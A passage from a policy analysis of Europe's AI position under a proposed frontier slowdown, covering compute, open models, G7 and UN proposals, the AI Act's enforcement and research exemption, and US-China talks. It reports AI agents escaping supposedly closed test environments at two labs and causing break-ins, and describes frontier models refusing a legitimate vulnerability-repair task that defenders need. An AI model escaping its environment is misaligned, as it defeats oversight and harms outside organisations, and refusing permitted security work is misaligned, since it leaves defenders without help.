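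Suppose half of Europe's speed comes from its own work and the other half rises and falls with the frontier. If the leaders alone slow to 0.5, Europe slows to 0.6, and the gap after two years is 9.6 months instead of 4.8. If all of Europe's speed depended on the frontier, Europe would slow to 0.4, and the gap would be 14.4 months, the same as in a general slowdown. With these numbers, the gap shrinks as long as more than a quarter of Europe's speed comes from its own work.

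A company that trains its own models in its own data centres could meet that condition without much difficulty. European developers might also hardly notice the slowdown in its first months, because a developer a year behind still has a year of the leaders' progress to learn from, at least where the leaders have published their methods or others have rediscovered them.

How much they can learn from open-weight models depends on how close those models are to the frontier. According to Epoch AI, the best open models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a similar gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests deserve more weight, for the same reason as in the new Intelligence Index. An open model ten months behind could still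 be useful to Mistral, whose own model scores lower than the best Chinese models.

A slower frontier could also give Europe time to remove some of its own obstacles. In *Pooling Europe's compute*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) name a lack of capital as the chief cause of Europe's lag. They also cite slow construction of power infrastructure, a small and scattered stock of chips, and the difficulty of getting EU member states to agree. Extra time would help with power lines and data centres, which take years to build whatever happens at the frontier, but it would do little for capital. Investors might put more money into Mistral if they thought it could catch up, or less if they expected AI as a whole to grow more slowly.

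The leading companies would also keep adding compute during a slowdown. Amodei's plan would restrict how quickly they use new models to develop better ones, but would not stop them from buying chips. After two years of slower progress, the American companies could have far more compute than today and use it to widen their lead again as soon as the rules allowed. A temporary slowdown is therefore worth much less to Europe than the 4.8 in the table suggests, unless European compute grows faster than American compute during it. The forecast that Europe's share will stay at 5% gives little reason to expect that.

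Only an actual slowdown could fully show how much the pace of Europe's progress in AI depends on the frontier. If European models kept improving at their old rate a year or more after the leaders had slowed, most of that pace would be Europe's own. Developers could provide some evidence sooner by disclosing how much of their code American models write and how much of their training data comes from other companies' models. A laboratory could also have one team work without American models for several weeks and compare its output with that of a similar team that still uses them. The American block in June 2026 came close to such an experiment, but it was short and customers could fall back on older models.

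### If China does not slow down

The example treats "the leaders" as a single group, but its arithmetic changes if China does not join a slowdown. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

If China starts the example seven months behind the United States and continues at today's frontier speed while the Americans slow to half of it, China catches up after 14 months and is five months ahead after 24. Europe is then 4.8 months behind the United States but 9.8 months behind China. The American slowdown has no effect on Europe's distance from China, because neither Europe nor China has changed speed. Europe is still closer to the world's best model than at the start, when it was 12 months behind, but the gain is much smaller than in the table.

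China would probably not keep its full speed. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so they might slow down as they neared the frontier and had less to copy. They also have less compute. Europe 2031 cites Epoch AI data that put China's share of the global total at around 11%, and forecasts a share of about 15% by 2031. Still, China has stayed within 14 months of the frontier with a small fraction of American compute, though this doesn't show whether it could lead.

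A Chinese lead would affect Europe's independence differently from an American one. Chinese developers publish many of their models, and a German company that runs DeepSeek on its own servers can keep using it if relations with Beijing deteriorate. But Ermisch notes that users cannot know what DeepSeek's developers may have censored, because the training data are not public. The supply of new models is also uncertain. In late October the strongest Chinese model on the Intelligence Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 46 points, 14 more than any model with published parameters. Its developer, Moonshot, had not yet published the model's parameters. If Chinese companies began to keep their best models to themselves, Europe would depend on China much as it now depends on the United States.

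The first evidence would come from the seven-month gap when American companies pause. If Chinese models catch up and keep improving at the same rate, China does not need an American lead to follow. If they stall just behind the frontier, a slowdown by the Americans alone would hold back all three regions. China would also need enough chips, and the database of AI chip imports in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which the group updated in November 2026, gives an idea of whether it is getting them.

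### Would a narrower gap secure access?

Even if Europe were less than five months behind, a German authority that rented an American model could lose access to it overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June. A smaller gap would mean a better European replacement, but the authority would still need the machines, contracts and staff to use it.

Mistral is selling Large 4 as such a replacement to businesses worried about losing access to closed models (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Customers can adapt the model and run it on their own servers. Mistral also runs it in Europe, under European law and without relying on other digital service providers. This makes access more secure, and Mistral achieved it with a model 32 points behind the frontier. However, a model with a trillion parameters needs expensive hardware, so many smaller organisations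 would still have to rent it. Mistral also trained Large 4 on American chips and will need more of them for its successor.

Large 4 may already be good enough for some users in computer security. In one test, a model must reproduce a real vulnerability in open-source software and then repair it. Mistral says Large 4 scores 82%, the highest of any model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score close to zero because they refuse the task. The result mainly shows that Large 4 will attempt the task, and an American model without safeguards might well do it better. But a security team responding to an attack needs a model that will help, and a refusal hinders the team as much as a lack of skill would. On a broader index of cybersecurity tests, Large 4 ties with the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash, so it is not the only open model a defender could choose.

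The remaining gap matters most for uses such as defending a power grid, where attackers may have a better model. A slower frontier would help defenders by giving European models time to improve and by limiting the models available to attackers. The second benefit would be smaller if Chinese developers kept publishing strong models, since attackers can download those too.

The government could find out how secure its access is without waiting for a slowdown. It could ask several authorities, hospitals and companies to work without American models for a few weeks and record which tasks stopped and why. If most work continued on Large 4 or another open-weight model, the distance to the frontier would matter less for Germany's independence than the ministry suggests. If work stopped because nobody had prepared a replacement, the remedy would be better purchasing and more computing capacity. The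 test would support the ministry's view that Europe needs stronger models of its own only if replacements were in place but too weak.

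## Can Europe get international rules for advanced AI?

A slowdown would have to bind companies in the United States to narrow Europe's gap, and Chinese companies too if it were to last. Neither Germany nor the EU can legislate for those countries. The digital ministry acknowledged this in September when it said effective regulation needs both countries. How much weight that remark deserves depends on what Germany did to involve them and what Europe can do without them.

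### Germany's proposal and the G7

Wildberger made his proposal before Amodei published his first essay. On 3 September, in response to the incidents with AI agents, he called for a global AI authority modelled on nuclear oversight, according to *Wildberger fordert globale KI-Behörde nach Vorbild der Atomaufsicht* (2026). "Die Risiken sind real" (the risks are real), he said. Ten days later his ministry said it wanted to take the idea to the G7, Unternehmen-Heute reported.

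The obvious model for an AI authority is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. An AI authority could similarly inspect the large computing centres where companies train frontier models, since these are hard to hide. But states without nuclear weapons must accept inspections of all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, choose which civilian sites to open. An AI authority with the same rules would inspect Germany more closely than the two countries with the strongest AI models, so Wildberger would have to change the rules on who must accept inspections.

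The G7 had already discussed AI at its summit in Évian that June. As the summit ended on 17 June, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for international regulation and said several democratic powers, which he did not name, would start building a platform for common AI standards. Sam Altman, who was visiting the summit, urged governments to set global standards and not leave their responsibility to companies like his own, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Macron*. The American block on Claude Fable 5 had begun five days before the summit ended, and the headline of the dpa-AFX report *ROUNDUP/G7-Gipfel* (2026) described growing concern about dependence on American AI.

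By early December, there was no public sign that the G7 had agreed to create an AI authority or that Germany had presented a draft for one, though officials may have discussed the idea privately. The timing was poor because the ministry spoke after the annual summit, and the United States takes the chair in 2027 under the group's usual rotation. The G7 has also tended to produce voluntary measures on AI, such as its 2023 code of conduct for developers.

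China's absence from the G7 further limits the plan. The G7 can settle a common position among democracies and then take it to Beijing, which is roughly the order of Amodei's second and third steps. But China would then receive finished rules from a group that excludes it. Macron had also justified regulation partly as a way to keep advanced systems from authoritarian regimes, which is unlikely to persuade Beijing to take part. On the day of the ministry's statement, an Anadolu Ajansı headline said China saw the proposal to slow AI as a "Cold War tactic". The host of a G7 summit can invite guests, but in 2027 the host would be the United States.

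The United Nations includes both countries, and Germany also pursued its aims there. In the week of the General Assembly, 22 heads of state and government called for stricter international oversight of advanced AI and set out a three-point plan, while critics warned of a sham solution (Reich (2026), in *Drei-Punkte-Plan formuliert*). On 23 September, the technology news site ifun.de reported that Germany and many other states supported an initiative for compulsory safety tests and independent checks of especially powerful models (Ben (2026), in *KI unter Kontrolle*). This was probably the 22 leaders' initiative.

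Germany's foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, criticised the AI companies' voluntary commitments at the UN. He wanted better testing before a model's release and a duty to report security flaws, according to ntv's *Wadephul warnt bei UN-Auftritt vor KI-Risiken* (2026). These proposals were more concrete than anything the digital ministry had said about international rules. But President Trump had just rejected stricter regulation, and Euronews' *Machtkampf um die KI* (2026) presented the week as a struggle between the United States, Europe and China over global rules. The UN includes both the United States and China, but any member can still refuse to accept new rules.

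### The Commission's answer to Amodei

The European Commission's first response resembled Berlin's. On 14 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the EU favoured AI innovation, but that companies had to prove their services were safe for citizens in order to operate in the bloc (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*). He took no position on the pace of development.

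Commission president Ursula von der Leyen did so two days later in her annual State of the Union address to the European Parliament. She said the heads of the most advanced companies had told the EU it was time to slow down on self-improving models. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) quotes her as adding, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too." She also borrowed Amodei's phrase "pace the frontier".

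Von der Leyen disagreed most sharply with Berlin over whether Europe needs to build frontier models at all. "We do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to draw the greatest value from it, she said. Soares and Jahangir call this a major shift from her 2025 address, which described European AI as essential to the continent's future independence. It also conflicts with Merz's claim in November that only front-runners can be sovereign. If she is right, Europe loses little when frontier development slows, because most of its gains come from using AI in factories, hospitals and farming. But her argument does not resolve the ministry's worry about foreign suppliers.

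The ministry named the United States and China as partners, the countries whose participation would matter most. Von der Leyen wanted to work with Canada and the United Kingdom, which are more likely to cooperate, on evaluating models, verification and early warning. This work could begin without a treaty, and the planned German safety institute could easily join it.

Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface takes a position between Brussels and Berlin. She told Soares and Jahangir that Europe needs technical depth in models and hardware but does not need to win the race to build ever larger models. She argued that expertise at the frontier, including the ability to evaluate AI systems, accumulates. This supports the ministry's view that regulators learn from developers, without requiring Europe to have the best model.

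Von der Leyen's speech promised less than its language suggested. The European Commission's official list of initiatives, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), includes a meeting of the main frontier laboratories on how Europe can support the industry's own efforts to pace frontier development, but no speed limit and no new law. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* that von der Leyen gave no date for the meeting and did not say which companies she would invite.

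Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked hearing Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale" by von der Leyen. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found it ironic that she praised guardrails while the Commission was working with the industry to loosen digital rules. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, welcomed her directness but said Brussels still could not say what it would do if nobody could show that a system would stay under human control. The response in the European Parliament was mixed, and sceptics noted that most leading developers are outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026).

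Crider's complaint has some force, since von der Leyen supported her case by quoting the developers, who have an interest in how the rules turn out. But unlike Amodei and the German ministry, the Commission has legal power over the companies.

### What Europe can do alone

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models face the strictest duties and must assess and reduce the risks those models pose. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month.

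On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Constantin (2026) argued in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that European law already included much of what Amodei wanted. That is fair on risk assessment, but the AI Act contains no waiting period before a company uses a new model to build the next one, and it does not require companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The Commission also cannot stop a company from training a model in California, though it can keep that model out of Europe.

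European rules can still affect what developers do elsewhere. A developer trains a model once and sells it in many countries, so a safety measure adopted for European customers often protects everyone. Developers could instead withhold the model from Europe, and how often they would do so depends on how much they earn there and how expensive the measure is.

Germany's role is narrower. On 11 June 2026 the Bundestag was due to pass the implementing law that Wildberger had presented in March. The law makes the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator of electricity, telecommunications and other networks, the central authority among several. Bitkom (2026) called this pragmatic but warned that Germany's 16 states could each interpret the rules differently, for instance when their public bodies use AI that the agency does not supervise centrally. The Bundesnetzagentur can act against an unlawful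 AI product on the German market, but the Commission remains responsible for supervising developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

The Commission began to use its powers in October, when its AI Office, which supervises developers, sent requests for information to the makers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said on 14 October that the requests concerned security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one question was whether models are run in environments they cannot break out of. Virkkunen named no companies, but Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, which the AI Office found insufficient.

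On 4 December Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins and could open them in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson did not confirm this, saying that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organisations based in the EU.

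### The research exemption

Any case against the two companies will have to deal with Article 2 of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Several lawyers argue that this puts the summer's incidents outside the Commission's authority, because they happened during tests. But Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

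The exemption makes sense because developers should look for dangerous abilities before they release a model, and a law that punished every alarming result would discourage them from looking. That reasoning is much weaker once an experiment harms someone outside the laboratory. The Act does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but its definition of such testing describes a deliberate trial, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic believed they were working in closed environments. The outcome may also differ between models, because it is harder to call a test pre-release research if customers are already using the model.

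The dispute matters beyond the two possible fines because self-improving AI and escaping swarms of agents, Amodei's main worries, could both arise inside a company long before it sells anything. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can supervise the products Europeans buy but has little say over internal development, where Amodei expects the worst accidents. The EU could amend the Act, but it would then have to persuade American companies to let it supervise their internal research.

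The Commission's strongest penalty, barring a model from the market, could also cause the loss of access that Europeans worry about. If the model were American, European customers would lose it much as they did in June. The power is most credible against a new model that nobody yet relies on, or where customers have a replacement ready. Better European models would therefore make the AI Act easier to enforce, which is a good argument for the ministry's policy of building, although the spokesperson did not make it.

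### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China, the two governments that the ministry wanted to involve, began talking to each other about AI in September, without Europe. After a summit that month, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In his November essay, Amodei praised the reporting hotline and linked to a White House fact sheet about the Chinese state visit. He also cited the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he says advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators.

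Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Catherine Thorbecke (2026) describes both versions in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that month that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

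| Step | Content | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel with China, September | A hotline for reporting AI incidents, with further cooperation encouraged | Written: White House fact sheet |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Support for steps similar to embedded evaluators | Written: published document |
| "Joint guardrails", November | No details | Spoken: Trump |
| Human control of AI, November | A general principle | China's account of the talks |
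| Humans in military decisions, November | Human involvement whenever AI is used | Spoken: Bessent |

The written steps are modest, and only one side has reported the more ambitious ones. A hotline could be valuable if agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese systems, because Beijing might otherwise think the attack was deliberate. But it is a way to report accidents and does not prevent them. The Accord advocates evaluators but does not require them. None of the five steps limits how quickly a company may develop AI.

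This is partly due to American politics. Trump opposes stricter regulation, and US officials argue that slowing down could give China an advantage. It is easier for them to support a hotline, which costs American companies nothing, than a limit on the pace of AI development. Any agreement on pace would also need a way to verify that both sides comply, and neither government has published one.

Germany has no seat in this dialogue. If an escaped American agent attacked a hospital in Hamburg, the German government would have to rely on its ordinary contacts in Washington. The United States and China could even meet the ministry's condition in a way Germany dislikes, by agreeing on rules that suit themselves and leaving Europe to follow them.

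### A realistic condition or a reason to wait?

The ministry's statement that regulation needs the United States and China may simply reflect how much power the two countries have over AI. It may also be a convenient way to postpone action, since a government could wait a very long time for them.

Anadolu reported that the two countries were needed for effective *international* oversight, which is almost true by definition, because the companies to be overseen are based there. In the Chinese account of Reuters' report, which left out "international", the spokesperson said that effective regulation needed them. That is a much stronger claim, and the Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic count against it, because a European regulator demanded answers from both companies within a month without permission from either government.

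The best evidence for the realistic reading is that the frontier developers and most of the compute are outside Europe, so nearly everything Amodei fears would happen there. If the research exemption covers what companies do before a release, the EU's main law does not apply at the most dangerous stage. Germany also acted on its own position. It had formally decided in June to set up its safety institute, and within ten days of the ministry's statement it was supporting compulsory tests at the UN.

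The best evidence for the other reading is what the ministry left out. The Commission's new powers were six weeks old when the spokesperson answered Amodei, but none of the reported remarks mentions them, and Jarzombek criticised the AI Act the same day. One of the two countries the ministry called essential is not in the forum it chose. The ministry's own project, an AI safety and security institute, was also unfinished. In August, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that the institute's scope was still unsettled, and argued for running it as a limited company, partly so that it could pay and hire more flexibly. Germany could decide the institute's scope and legal form without American or Chinese agreement.

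The realistic reading explains Germany's conduct better, because a government looking for an excuse would have had little reason to push for compulsory tests at the UN. But only some rules need a global agreement. Nobody can limit the speed of American and Chinese AI development without the cooperation of both governments. Europe can already demand safety documents, examine the models it buys, fine careless developers and share its findings with Britain and Canada. If the ministry used the lack of a global agreement as a reason to hold back on these measures, it would delay them, whatever its intention.

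Germany may soon have to take a position on how broadly the AI Act applies. If the Commission opens its investigations, Germany can support a broad interpretation, under which developers are responsible for what escapes from their tests, or side with the lawyers who want to keep research exempt. The broad interpretation would subject Germany's own planned frontier laboratories to the same supervision.
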